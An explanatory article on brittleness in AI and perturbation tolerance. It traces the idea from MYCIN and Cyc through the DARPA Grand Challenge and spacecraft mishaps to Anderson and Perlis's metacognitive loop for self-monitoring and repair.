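# Brittleness in AI and perturbation tolerance as a design goal

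## What are brittleness and perturbation tolerance?

In artificial intelligence (AI), brittleness is an abrupt loss of performance when circumstances differ slightly from those a system was designed or trained for. Perturbation tolerance is the ability to return quickly to the expected level of performance after such a change. In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis called brittleness arguably the most important problem in AI and proposed perturbation tolerance as the goal for addressing it. Complaints about brittleness arose earlier, around expert systems, which were programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied hand-written rules to a narrow field such as medicine or chemistry.

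### A program outside its field

MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Physicians answered its questions about the patient, the suspected organisms, the symptoms and the laboratory results, and it matched the answers against its rules to recommend a course of antibiotics. John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) reports that, in this field, MYCIN scored above medical students, interns and practising physicians, and level with specialists who worked under the same conditions.

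McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, then described what happens when a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then, because the diarrhoea is the urgent problem in cholera.

The cause was the limited range of things MYCIN could represent. Its variables covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness, death, doctors or hospitals. It did not really represent patients either, since it never compared one patient's infection with another's. As a result, no rule could require a treatment to work before the patient died.

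McCarthy also mentioned a milder failure. MYCIN was finished before doctors understood Legionnaires' disease, and it replied "unrecognized response" to any bacterium missing from its list. A user who gets that reply can see that something has gone wrong, but the cholera advice looks just like MYCIN's good advice. McCarthy expected a physician to know to treat the diarrhoea and to look elsewhere for how to do it, so the patient's safety depended on knowledge that the program lacked.

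### The word in the 1980s

McCarthy used "brittle" to mean that such programs are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd quoted his passage in *CYC* (1985) and emphasised problems that a program's builders had not foreseen. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum described an expert system as working on a high plateau of competence until it reaches the edge of its knowledge, where its competence drops steeply. They suggested that a program for diagnosing skin disease might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. In their account, the plateau is so narrow because between 50 and 1,000 if-then rules are enough for competence at many useful tasks, so builders can get good results without giving the program any general knowledge. People's competence also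 drops at the edge of their expertise, but less steeply. For example, an engineer baffled by an unfamiliar circuit can still look for a break in it, or turn the device off and on.

Researchers who agreed that AI systems were brittle disagreed about how to fix them. Lenat's solution was Cyc, a vast hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, which he and R. V. Guha described in the 1990 book *Building Large Knowledge Based Systems*. Davies (1999), in a summary of the book, puts the first part of the planned store at about ten million entries. John Holland's 1986 chapter "Escaping brittleness" proposed learning instead. Frey and Slate, who built a program based on Holland's approach, describe systems that create their own lists of condition-action rules and apply them in parallel to messages about the current environment. Lenat and his co-authors had already considered machine learning and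 doubted that it would scale, because they thought a program must know a great deal before it can learn much.

Both approaches widen the range of situations a system can handle. Anderson and Perlis accepted that every system will sometimes face situations outside its range, and proposed that it respond with a cycle of self-monitoring and repair, which they named the metacognitive loop.

### The definitions of 2005

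Anderson and Perlis define performance as any measurable aspect of a system's operation, such as the speed of its reasoning, the validity of its inferences, its success rate, or its average reward over time. A perturbation is any change, in the world or in the system itself, that affects performance. *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) gives examples of internal perturbations, including sensors that drift out of calibration, parts that wear or break, and knowledge bases that grow unwieldy or lose some of their contents.

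An expectation is a system's explicit prediction about its own performance or the result of an action. An anomaly is a mismatch between an expectation and what the system then observes. Perturbation tolerance is the ability to quickly re-establish the desired or expected level of performance after a perturbation.

Anderson and Perlis imagine a robot geologist that shows how the terms relate. At a desert test site on Earth, the robot classified rocks with over 90 per cent accuracy. On Mars, it labels nearly every sample "unknown". The unfamiliar rocks are the perturbation, and classifying them is the performance that suffers. Every component still works as its designers intended, so a search for broken parts would find nothing. The run of unknowns is an anomaly, from which a repair can start, only if the robot expects most samples to fall into a known class.

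MYCIN was in that second position, and it was worse off than the robot because its variables had no value for death. Someone would have had to rebuild its representation before giving it the expectation that patients survive treatment. As built, it would not have detected an anomaly even if a hundred cholera patients had died.

A perturbation and an anomaly can also occur separately. In a noisy environment, an unlucky run of results may violate an expectation even though nothing has changed, which is a false alarm. A change can also matter without violating any expectation. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a new reward in a region the system has learned to avoid. Performance stays the same, so the system carries on and never collects the reward. Strictly, the 2005 definition does not count this as a perturbation because measured performance has not changed, so it covers missed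 opportunities less well than harm.

The definition also leaves the target level of performance vague. If a change halves the reward available everywhere in an environment, no system can return to its old average, however well it adapts, so a fair test must compare it with the best level still attainable. "Desired" and "expected" performance can differ in such cases, and Anderson and Perlis do not choose between them. They also do not give a numerical threshold for "quickly".

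### From elaboration tolerance to perturbation tolerance

Anderson and colleagues present perturbation tolerance as a generalisation of McCarthy's "elaboration tolerance", which they take from a 1998 paper. Elaboration tolerance measures how easily a reasoning agent can add axioms (basic statements taken as true) to its knowledge or delete them. McCarthy worked on the idea for years, using a river-crossing puzzle as his test case.

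*Missionaries and Cannibals* describes a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat them. A programmer can describe every situation by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. A program then starts at (3, 3, 1), searches for a safe route to (0, 0, 0), and finds one that takes eleven crossings.

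McCarthy (1988), in a draft on the subject, suggested a small complication in which each bank has only one oar and a boat with one oar can carry only one person. A human solver sees at once that one cannibal can row over alone and bring back the second oar, after which the old solution works as before. (A missionary cannot make the trip, since he would leave two missionaries with three cannibals.) The three-number program has no way to represent oars, so its programmer must redesign the description of a situation and rewrite the rules for legal moves, although the new fact takes one sentence to state in English. A formalism with high elaboration tolerance would need only a few added statements about oars.

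McCarthy's idea applies only to formal, symbolic systems, so Anderson and colleagues widened it. A robot may also contain sensors, motor controllers and learned behaviours, and coping with a change may mean altering any of these. Recalibrating a camera or retraining a neural network counts towards perturbation tolerance, even though neither involves adding axioms.

However, "generalisation" describes the step loosely, because elaboration tolerance is a property of a notation, while perturbation tolerance is a property of a working system. One can judge elaboration tolerance from the text of a theory without running any program, but perturbation tolerance shows only over time, in how fast performance returns. For example, a program might use an elaboration-tolerant theory that easily accepts new facts about oars but have no way to detect that an oar is missing, so its performance would not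 recover.

### Withstanding a change and recovering from it

SEBoK's *System Resilience*, an entry in a reference guide for systems engineers, lists avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity as the basic means of resilience. David Woods (2015), who studies how complex organisations handle surprise, sorted the many technical uses of the word "resilience" into four groups. Some writers mean rebound, the return to equilibrium after a shock. Others use the word as a synonym for robustness. Woods uses it for what he calls graceful extensibility, a system's ability to stretch when a surprise challenges its limits. The fourth use is for the ability to keep adapting over many cycles of change.

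Robustness here means keeping performance acceptable throughout a stated range of changes, without needing to recover. Engineers who prove guarantees of this kind call the range the uncertainty set, and they must fix it in advance. Woods likewise limits robustness to "well-modeled disruptions" in slides on the website of the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022). What he calls the boundary lies beyond those disruptions. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), he defines brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system past that boundary. This is nearly the same idea as Lenat and Feigenbaum's plateau. He adds that the boundary moves, and that the people responsible for a system tend to be overconfident about where it lies.

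His example of graceful extensibility is a hospital emergency department after a mass-casualty event. The department draws in new resources and changes its priorities while patients are still arriving, rather than collapsing and then recovering. Perturbation tolerance, as Anderson and Perlis define it, is closest to rebound, because it is measured by a return to a previous level. But they are also interested in changes that nobody modelled, which makes their approach closer to Woods's than to that of people who build robust systems.

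An invented example shows why the choice between withstanding and recovering matters. Three systems do the same task for 10,000 steps, and each step earns a score between 0 and 1. Systems A and B normally score 0.70. A perturbation drops either system's score to 0.20, after which it climbs back in a straight line, over 500 steps for A and 5,000 for B. System C is so cautious that no perturbation in its range affects it, but this caution lowers its score to 0.60 at every step.

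One can compare the three by how much each loses against a constant score of 0.70, measured as the area between its performance curve over time and the 0.70 line. For A, this area is a triangle 0.50 high and 500 steps long, or ½ × 0.50 × 500 = 125. B's triangle is ten times as long, so B loses 1,250. C loses 0.10 at each of 10,000 steps, for a total of 1,000. Anderson and colleagues similarly measure a repair's benefit by the area between the performance curves with and without it. If B is what A would be without its repair mechanism, the mechanism prevents a loss of 1,125 per perturbation.

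Now let ten perturbations arrive, one every 1,000 steps from the start.

| System | Response to a perturbation | Loss with one perturbation | Loss with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | falls to 0.20, recovers in 500 steps | 125 | 1,250 |
| B | falls to 0.20, recovers in 5,000 steps | 1,250 | 4,500 |
| C | stays at 0.60 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A has time to recover fully between perturbations, so it loses ten times 125, and C now does better. The two designs tie at eight perturbations. In general, if each fall has depth *d* and recovery lasts *T* steps, a system that recovers loses *k* × ½*dT* over *k* separate perturbations. A robust system that gives up *g* at each of *N* steps loses *gN* regardless of *k*. The system that recovers therefore loses less as long as *k* is smaller than 2*gN*/(*dT*). Halving A's recovery time would raise the break-even point from eight perturbations to sixteen.

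B fares worst of the three and never gets back to 0.70. In the 1,000 steps between shocks it climbs only from 0.20 to 0.30, and the next shock returns it to 0.20, so it stays in that range for the whole run. Its loss is below ten full triangles (12,500) only because each new shock arrives long before B has recovered from the last one, and so lowers it only a little. Woods calls this pattern in organisations decompensation, where disturbances cascade and responses are too slow to keep pace.

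Area is a crude measure in that it treats a short, deep drop in score as equal to a long, shallow one. After a single perturbation, A spends 300 steps below 0.50. If a score below 0.50 means a crashed aircraft, A would be unacceptable despite its small total loss. C would be the only acceptable design of the three, provided that the perturbation lies within the range its designers allowed for. Outside that range, C's score could drop to 0.20 or lower, and C has no mechanism for recovering.

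## Why not foresee every contingency?

Designers usually protect a system by anticipating what might go wrong and building in a response to each case. In 2005, Anderson and Perlis accepted that designers can often anticipate a system's problems, and doubted only that this would be the most effective strategy in the long run. Anderson and colleagues went further in 2006, writing that the strategy had failed repeatedly and often spectacularly, a claim that can be checked against the historical record. In *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* (2008), Schmill, Oates and colleagues called the practice defensive design and judged it "often a losing battle".

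### The argument in steps

The case for self-monitoring in the 2006 paper comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The world is vast, endlessly detailed and always changing, so no designer can describe all of it.
2. Nobody can know in advance which of its features will matter to a system, so every list of possible failures has gaps.
3. A system is small by comparison, and its designers know its performance variables.
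4. Any change in the world that matters to the system will show in its performance, and the system can ignore the rest.
5. Therefore a system can monitor itself more easily than it can model the world, and in doing so it will catch problems that its designers left off their list.

Suppose that twenty conditions, such as dust, low sun or a wet road, can each be present or absent. They can combine in 2²⁰ ways, just over a million, and no team could prepare a tested response to each combination. A vehicle that checks its speed, its distance from the route and its fuel consumption monitors only three quantities, however many conditions there are. This comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because most combinations need no special response, and a single rule such as "slow down when visibility is poor" covers many of them.

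Anderson and colleagues compare self-monitoring with three alternatives. They dismiss the first, ignoring the problem, without argument. They argue against building everything in at the outset with two cases, a vehicle stuck at a fence and a satellite that turned away from Earth. They argue against continually monitoring and modelling a large part of the world from the premises above. In their view, a system should still observe its surroundings and check the outcome of each action. After an anomaly, it may also need to look for something in particular, such as evidence to settle which of two conflicting beliefs is true. This search stays small because the anomaly indicates where to look.

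Premise 4 is the easiest to doubt, because a change may not affect performance until it is too late. Anderson and Perlis warn of systems that follow their programming over "the proverbial cliff", but a vehicle approaching a real cliff makes good progress right up to the edge. Only a sensor or map that represents the drop can help, so somebody must have anticipated drops. Premise 3 also has a weakness. A delivery robot can measure how far it has travelled but perhaps not whether it left the parcel at the right house, and somebody must still have anticipated which expectations to give it.

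The conclusion also covers only detection. If every failure needed its own remedy, designers would have to list remedies instead of failures, which would be no easier. Schmill and colleagues therefore add that the many possible perturbations cause only a limited number of kinds of failure, and that even fewer coping strategies will deal with them. They present this as their main scientific hypothesis, still to be tested.

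### The vehicle at the fence

In March 2004, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles qualified on a mile-long obstacle course, but none got further than 7.4 miles along the 142-mile race route.

Anderson and Perlis describe an entry that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. If it had expected to move forward, they argue, it could have noticed that it wasn't. Later papers add details. In the 2006 version, the vehicle had to be stopped before it burned out its motors. In *The Metacognitive Loop*, Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues say that the fence was chain-link and that the robot stayed there, spinning its wheels. None of the three papers names the vehicle or gives a source for the story.

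One entry in DARPA's race-day summary, reproduced in Engadget's *Grand Challenge Hijinks* (2004), fits it well. Team Caltech's vehicle went through a fence at mile 1.3, could not come back through, and was out of the race. The team's own account from the following year supports the identification. In *DARPA Technical Paper*, Murray, Burdick and colleagues (2005) use the example of a vehicle pushing against a barbed-wire fence that its sensors cannot see to explain how their new vehicle, Alice, would handle faults. They do not say outright that the 2004 vehicle, Bob, had done this, but that is the natural reading.

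Neither source mentions motors. DARPA's summary reports that another vehicle, the Red Team's, went off course and snagged on an obstacle, and that the rubber on its front wheels then caught fire. The retellings may have merged the two incidents.

The confirmed part of the story supports Anderson and Perlis on detection. A simple check on forward progress would have revealed the trouble without any knowledge of fences. It might not have got Bob back into the race, since by then the vehicle was off the route and on the wrong side of a fence it had broken through. *DARPA's Robo-Race Fix* (2004) reports that DARPA officials instead blamed the vehicles' failures on poor perception and an inability to learn from experience. On that view, the remedy was to see the fence and stay on the road, with self-monitoring as a backup.

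### The satellite that turned away from Earth

In the other case, mission control told a satellite to turn and examine something away from Earth, but left out the command to turn back. Its antenna then pointed the wrong way, so no correction could reach it. Anderson and Perlis (2005) say the satellite was lost. The 2006 paper also describes it as lost, but adds that mission control waited months for the orbit to bring it back to where it could receive commands, which sounds more like a long interruption. Haidarian and colleagues say the satellite was NASA's but not what became of it.

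Several documented mishaps partly resemble this story. In 1998, controllers lost contact with SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the Sun, and spent months recovering it. According to NASA's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013), engineers had rewritten a command sequence in 1997 to reduce wear on a gyroscope, an instrument that measures rotation. The new sequence switched the gyroscope off when it was not in use, but lacked the function to restart it when the spacecraft entered safe mode. This omission matches the missing command in the story, but not the turn towards a star.

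In 2023, a series of planned commands accidentally turned the Voyager 2 probe's antenna two degrees away from Earth. Universe Today reported that the probe was programmed to reset its orientation several times a year, with the next reset due on 15 October. The mistake therefore threatened months without contact, but not necessarily the loss of the probe.

Magellan, which mapped Venus in the early 1990s, had a safeguard that acted at once. *Magellan Command Error Cause Lost of Four Mapping Orbits*, a release from JPL, which ran the mission for NASA, says that the ground team had sent command files too close together. The onboard computer responded with a routine that pointed the main antenna at Earth and turned off the radar and tape recorders. Engineers never lost contact and had the spacecraft working normally by morning.

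Anderson and Perlis suggested that a satellite should have a general expectation of frequent contact with Earth. The designers of Magellan and Voyager 2 had already prepared for trouble in similarly general terms. They only needed to predict that a probe might somehow end up confused or facing the wrong way, not that a timing slip or a faulty pointing command would occur. Preparing for one effect is much easier than listing all its causes, as premise 4 implies. But the designers prepared these safeguards in advance, so they are also examples of successful anticipation. Voyager 2's reset runs on a schedule, so the probe does not even need to detect an anomaly.

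A probe can sometimes recover even when its antenna points away from Earth. Voyager 1 once lost contact because its optical sensor had locked on to Alpha Centauri instead of Canopus. According to JPL's *Radio Contact with Voyager 1 Re-established*, commands from the ground still got through and turned it back. But a general recovery routine can fail when the parts it needs are not working. In 2014, the signal from STEREO-B, a probe that observes the Sun, faded out after a reset that was part of a test. SpaceRef reported that the star tracker, which works out the probe's orientation from images of stars, had supplied no data, so the probe could not aim its antenna properly.

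### More knowledge, or less

Lenat's Cyc project offers a different way to deal with the unforeseen. It is a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge rather than a list of contingencies, so the gaps in such lists do not count directly against it. A program given the facts that wire is hard to see, that fences block vehicles and that turning wheels normally move a car could work out why its car was stationary, even if nobody had written an entry about invisible fences.

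Haidarian and colleagues reply to this general approach, though they do not mention Cyc. However much a system knows, they argue, the world will produce anomalies that fall outside its knowledge. In their view, people manage because they have a few strategies for almost any trouble, such as trying again, asking for help, checking the equipment or giving up. Perlis (2010), in *BICA and Beyond*, makes a related point about logics designed to handle exceptions. For example, birds normally fly and penguins do not, but a penguin fitted with a propeller might. He says a formal account of such exceptions is useful once a system has learned of them, but nobody can write them all down beforehand.

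No store of knowledge is complete, but a system still needs knowledge to respond well when something goes wrong. Trying again makes sense after a lost radio message, but it makes things worse when a wheel is digging itself into sand. To choose well between trying again and asking for help, a system has to know something about wheels and sand. Lenat and Feigenbaum's baffled engineer uses general strategies, but even these work because the engineer knows how devices tend to fail.

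The roboticist Rodney Brooks instead did without a central store of knowledge. He built a robot's control system in layers, each responding directly to what the sensors detect. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while another makes it wander. The layers affect one another directly only by activating or suppressing certain pathways. Such a robot has no detailed model of the world that could be wrong or out of date, so his approach avoids the difficulty in premise 1.

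Anderson and Perlis agreed that this design gives fast, fluid reactions, but rejected Brooks's claim that it could achieve the flexibility of human intelligence. They argued that a robot must also be able to deliberate and reconsider to be that flexible. They proposed keeping the reactive layers and adding a reasoning layer above them, which could retrain the lower layers as well as suppress them.

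At the fence, a layer that responds only to visible obstacles would have done nothing, but one that picked a new heading every few seconds might have freed the vehicle by luck, without needing an expectation of progress. Haidarian and colleagues themselves recommend small random movements for a stuck robot. Brooks's method may therefore be the simpler way to escape easy traps, although a robot that keeps no record of its failure could drive straight back into the fence. The Caltech thesis *System Architectures and Environment Modeling for High-Speed Autonomous Navigation* compares reactive, behaviour-based and deliberative control for desert driving, and treats the choice between them as dependent on the task and the environment.

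Machine learning also reduces the need for hand-written lists. Perlis objected that learning systems are often slow and do not decide what, when or how to learn, because they cannot recognise when something has gone wrong. In *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition* (2007), Anderson, Schmill and colleagues concluded that learning and common-sense reasoning need each other. Reasoning would determine what to learn and when, and trainable components would turn those decisions into better behaviour.

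### The race a year later

The 2006 paper's claim about history already had a counter-example when the paper appeared. In October 2005, nineteen months after the first race, five vehicles completed a 131.6-mile Grand Challenge course in the Mojave. The winner, Stanford's Stanley, averaged 19.1 miles per hour, according to Vision Systems Design's *Stanford's Stanley wins DARPA Grand Challenge*. In 2008, Schmill and colleagues were still using the 2004 race as their evidence against defensive design.

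Much of the improvement came from preparation. *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain* describes two other robots that finished the 212-kilometre course in about seven hours. They combined laser and radar sensing with a route that people had helped plan. Before the race, the robots had driven more than 3,500 kilometres of desert trails.

Murray and colleagues gave Caltech's Alice a feature much closer to what Anderson and Perlis wanted, a supervisory controller that could change how the vehicle operated when it detected a fault. They defined a fault as any state in which the vehicle did not perform as intended, and they grouped faults by their effect on performance, so barbed wire and wire mesh would both count as an "unseen blocking obstacle". Alice was not among the five finishers. One vehicle's result is weak evidence about self-monitoring in general,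 but the race gives no reason to think that self-monitoring was the main thing the 2004 vehicles lacked.

The finishers also succeeded partly through trial and error. Teams drove their vehicles until something went wrong, found the cause and changed the design. Murray and colleagues recorded raw sensor data so they could replay it through the software and check that a change had solved the problem. Between runs, engineers carried out the same cycle of noticing, assessing and repairing that Anderson and Perlis wanted the machine to perform itself. Caltech could account for an unseen fence in its 2005 design, very likely because Bob had already encountered one.

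This method becomes less effective as the remaining problems become rarer. If a vehicle meets a hazard at random, on average once every *d* kilometres, the probability that it never meets the hazard in *T* kilometres of testing is e^(−*T*/*d*). With 3,500 kilometres of testing, a hazard that occurs once every 500 kilometres has less than one chance in a thousand of being missed, while one that occurs once every 50,000 kilometres has a 93 per cent chance. This hardly matters for a race, since the chance of meeting the rarer hazard on a 212-kilometre course is only about 0.4 per cent. But a fleet that drives a million kilometres a week would meet it about twenty times a week.

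Driverless taxis operate on that larger scale. Companies such as Waymo now carry paying passengers in them, after years of engineering, data collection and testing. A fleet's size helps as well as hurts, because a hazard that one car meets can lead to a change in all of them. A machine-learning network trained on images of many fences may also recognise one that no engineer described. The company's staff can decide what the system needs to learn next, which answers Perlis's objection without leaving that decision to the car.

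The taxis and the 2005 finishers are strong evidence against the general claim that building in solutions at design time fails. They do not refute premise 2, because a well-tested system can still encounter something new, as when a power cut in San Francisco left driverless taxis stalled in the streets. The change has been in how often this happens and how much harm it does. A designer's list can omit endlessly many cases and still be good enough if those cases are rare and a failure does little harm.

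Self-repair is most valuable where engineers cannot step in between failures. Anderson and Perlis mention Mars rovers, undersea exploration and battlefield reconnaissance, where human help is not always available. A taxi company can collect a stalled car and update the rest of its fleet, but the operators of a lone spacecraft that no longer receives commands cannot retrieve it or update its software.

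## How can a system notice, assess and repair a failure nobody foresaw?

A machine that its engineers cannot reach has to find and correct its own failures. Anderson and Perlis designed the metacognitive loop for this purpose and named it after metacognition, thinking about one's own thinking. The loop is a program that runs alongside a host system and repeats three steps. It notes an anomaly, assesses its importance and likely cause, and guides a response into place. It then keeps monitoring the host to check that the response worked.

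Schmill and colleagues compare this to a person from the desert who lands on a skating rink. The person's usual stride feels wrong, which is the anomaly. They realise that the surface is unusual, slow down and start learning to walk on ice. This requires a sense of how walking normally feels, but no specific preparation for ice.

### Turning a failed expectation into a contradiction

Anderson and Perlis used active logic to note anomalies. In active logic, each inference takes one time step, and a conclusion enters the program's knowledge base, its store of current beliefs, only when the program has derived it. *Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition* (Perlis and Cox, 2012) gives the example of a program that holds P, "if P then Q" and "if Q then R". The program reaches Q after one step and R after two, whereas the programming language Prolog would give R immediately.

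A clock rule updates the program's belief about the current time at every step. Other beliefs carry over to the next step unless the knowledge base also contains their negation. The program can therefore account for the time its own reasoning takes and conclude, for example, that a plan now needs more time than is left before a deadline.

Anderson and Perlis illustrate the method with someone waiting at a restaurant for a friend who is due at noon. The program follows a general rule: when an event is due, it adds the belief that the event has happened. Each step lasts a minute here to make the example readable, but real active-logic programs run much faster.

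| Time | What changes in the knowledge base |
|---|---|
| 11:59 | It holds "friend not in sight", from perception, and an expectation of seeing the friend at 12:00 |
| 12:00 | The clock reaches the expected time, so the rule applies |
| 12:01 | The rule produces an instruction to assert "friend in sight" |
| 12:02 | "Friend in sight" now stands beside "friend not in sight" |
| 12:03 | A record appears that these two beliefs contradicted each other at 12:02, and neither belief carries over |

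In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a friend's lateness could lead the program to conclude that the moon is made of cheese. Deriving that conclusion takes at least two inferences. Active logic records the contradiction one step after it appears and takes the two conflicting beliefs out of use, so the program no longer has the premises it needs for the second inference.

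This approach uses one rule for spotting contradictions to detect many kinds of trouble, including conflicting reports, failed actions and missed deadlines. It can seem roundabout, since a program could directly compare an expected value with an observed one. It also adds to the program's beliefs, for one step, the false statement that it can see someone who is absent, so the programmer must make sure no other rule acts on that statement.

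Active logic detects a contradiction only when the program holds both a statement and its negation. Beliefs can also conflict indirectly, through consequences that the program has not yet derived. Anderson and Perlis point out that no general procedure can decide whether a set of beliefs in a sufficiently expressive language is consistent. They accept that a conflict may go unnoticed until some inference exposes it, but argue that one that causes trouble will probably surface eventually.

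The lunch expectation also works only once, because the clock never returns to 12:00. If the program responds by phoning the friend, it needs a new expectation, such as an answer within a minute, to detect whether the call succeeded.

### From lists of repairs to linked networks

In the 2005 design, the loop looked up each anomaly in a stored list of anomaly types, each linked to a list of possible repairs. The late friend counted as a missed appointment, and the first repair for that was to phone. If nothing matched, the loop used a general option such as asking for help. Some repairs only required a new belief, while others required retraining part of the host, such as a neural network that controlled movement.

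The loop could trigger training for almost every part of the system, or even request a new component, but nothing trained the loop itself. Anderson and Perlis found the idea intriguing but left it for later, so a mistake in the loop's design would remain until a person corrected it.

The team built its first loops into particular hosts, with rules that depended on how each host worked. It then tried to make one loop that could plug into any host. Schmill, Josyula and colleagues, in *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*, describe three linked networks of concepts for this purpose:

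- **Indications** describe what went wrong in general terms, such as "reward not received".
- **Failures** describe possible causes, such as a faulty sensor or an error in the host's model of the world.
- **Responses** run from general repairs, such as "modify predictive models", to specific actions that the host can carry out.

Earlier versions linked indications directly to responses. The team added the network of failures because one symptom can have several causes, and some causes become plausible only when several symptoms occur together. The middle of each network is the same for every host. The designer connects the host's sensors, expectations and available corrections at the edges.

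The main example is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. It moves around an eight-by-eight grid. As it steps onto a square that normally holds a reward, it expects to receive the reward, and it expects one of its coordinates to fall by one while the other stays the same. If someone has moved the reward, the coordinates change as expected but no reward arrives, which activates "reward not received". This points to either a faulty sensor or an out-of-date model. An out-of-date model suggests changing the learner's settings, or erasing what it has learned and starting again.

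By 2008, Schmill and colleagues were running the three networks as a Bayesian network, in which evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. Cox and Perlis explain in *Self-adjusting autonomous systems* that every variable is either true or false. The program observes directly whether an indication is present, but can only estimate the probability of a failure. A response counts as true if it is likely to repair the failure.

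A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why the network of failures helps. In this example, at most one cause applies. A broken reward sensor and a moved reward each have a 0.9 chance of producing a missing reward, while an isolated fluke has a 0.01 chance. The sensor later registers a reward on another square, which has a 0.05 chance of happening if the sensor is broken and a 0.9 chance otherwise.

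| Possible cause | Initial belief | After the missing reward | After a reward elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Moved reward | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Isolated fluke | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Multiplying each initial belief by the chance that its cause would produce a missing reward gives 0.018, 0.072 and 0.009. Dividing each of these by their total, 0.099, gives the new beliefs in the third column. The fourth column repeats the calculation with the new evidence. Checking the sensor might still be worthwhile after one symptom, but there is little reason to suspect it after two.

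### Choosing which repair to try first

The loop must then weigh how likely each repair is to work against how much it costs. In the 2008 version, the host declares a cost for each response, and the loop calculates

score = cost × (1 − belief that the repair will work).

Schmill and colleagues write that the loop tries responses "in reverse order of their expected cost", which could mean highest or lowest first. In other papers, the team says that the loop chooses the response with the highest expected utility, so it presumably tries the one with the lowest expected cost first.

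Suppose the learner can explore more by trying more random moves, at a cost of 3 and with a belief of 0.6 that this will work. It can also relearn everything, at a cost of 10 and with a belief of 0.8. Exploration scores 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and relearning scores 10 × 0.2 = 2.0, so the loop tries exploration first. If that fails, the belief that exploration will work may drop to 0, which raises exploration's score to 3.0, and the loop tries relearning next.

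When extra exploration fails, the loop also passes that result through all three networks. The failure might suggest that the learner's whole model is out of date, which would raise the belief in relearning. If that belief rose to 0.9, relearning would score only 1.0.

However, the formula can rank responses poorly. If the belief in relearning were 0.6, relearning would score 4.0, and exploration would still rank first at 3.0 even though it had just failed. Schmill and colleagues' loop moves on to the next most highly rated response, so it presumably sets failed ones aside, but the formula alone does not. A free response, such as ignoring the anomaly, would always score 0, however unlikely it was to help.

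The formula also counts a repair's cost only when the repair fails. A repair with a cost of 100 and a belief of 0.99 scores 1.0, so it ranks ahead of a repair with a cost of 2 and a belief of 0.4, which scores 1.2. But trying the lower-cost repair first has an average cost of 2 + 0.6 × 100 = 62, while trying the other one first has an average cost of just over 100. If the repairs succeed or fail independently, dividing each cost by its belief and trying the repairs from the smallest result to the largest gives the lowest average cost. Exploration and relearning stay in the same order under this method, with results of 5 and 12.5.

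It is also hard to tell when a repair has failed. A learner that has erased everything it knew will perform badly for a while, even if relearning is the right choice. The loop has to wait long enough for a good repair to work, but not so long that it prolongs a bad one. Some repairs also depend on chance or on feedback from the host. In 2008, Schmill and colleagues were still working out when to reopen a case.

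### Strategies for almost any failure

Haidarian and colleagues give these examples of general strategies:

- try again
- ask for help
- ignore the anomaly
- give up on the task
- make small random changes
- confirm the data
- check the equipment
- shut down
- start training

Elsewhere the team adds two more responses, postponing the task and recalibrating sensors. Not all of the responses lead to recovery in the sense of perturbation tolerance. Training may restore performance to its old level, and checking the equipment may reveal how to restore it. Giving up or shutting down may be sensible, but the system still fails to do its job.

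A repair can also go wrong and produce new anomalies. If the loop keeps trying to repair its own repairs, it could use all its time on itself. Anderson and Perlis prevent this with the clock in active logic. When enough time passes without progress towards a goal, the delay counts as an anomaly, and the loop must abandon the goal, postpone it or ask for help. The program can allow more time for more important goals. Anderson and Perlis also wanted the loop to be simple and fast, without attempting deep reasoning.

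Their dialogue program ALFRED, which turns typed English into commands for other software, is an example. If a user does not answer in time, ALFRED repeats the question. If the silence continues, it asks whether everything is all right, and then stops expecting a reply.

Dropping the expectation is reasonable when the user has gone to lunch. But doing so could also hide a serious failure, because a system can remove any anomaly by expecting less. A delivery robot that learned to expect half its parcels to go missing would no longer treat those losses as an anomaly. Designers therefore need to set some expectations that the loop cannot lower, especially where "expected" performance might drift from "desired" performance.

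### Who supplies the expectations?

The most serious objection is that the loop still depends on its designer's foresight, because a designer who did not foresee a problem may not have given the system an expectation that would reveal it. Haidarian and colleagues say the designer provides the first expectations, and admit that their approach may seem merely to push the problem "into another form".

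Their reply has two parts. The first is the hypothesis that a few types of failure and response cover most cases. Schmill, Josyula and colleagues support this with two examples from very different programs. In one, a program playing the tank game Bolo plans to capture gun posts by driving over them. This works for neutral posts, but a hostile one destroys the tank. In the other, a user tells ALFRED to send "the Boston train" to New York, and it picks the wrong one of several trains in Boston. The user says no and repeats the command, which leaves ALFRED with contradictory beliefs about what the user wants.

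In both cases, the loop classifies the failure as an "unanticipated state change" and traces it to an error in one of the program's models. The tank program learns that firing disables a hostile post and adds this step to its plan. ALFRED first deletes the older of the two intentions. This removes the contradiction but does not correct the choice of train, so the problem recurs when the command is repeated. The loop then re-evaluates the assumption that any Boston train will do, and ALFRED picks another.

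The examples show that one set of concepts can describe both failures, but "model error" is so broad that it would fit almost any mistaken belief. The useful detail comes from the hosts, since the tank program already had a firing action and a method for revising its plans, and ALFRED kept a record of how it had interpreted the command. Without these, the same diagnosis would not have led to a repair.

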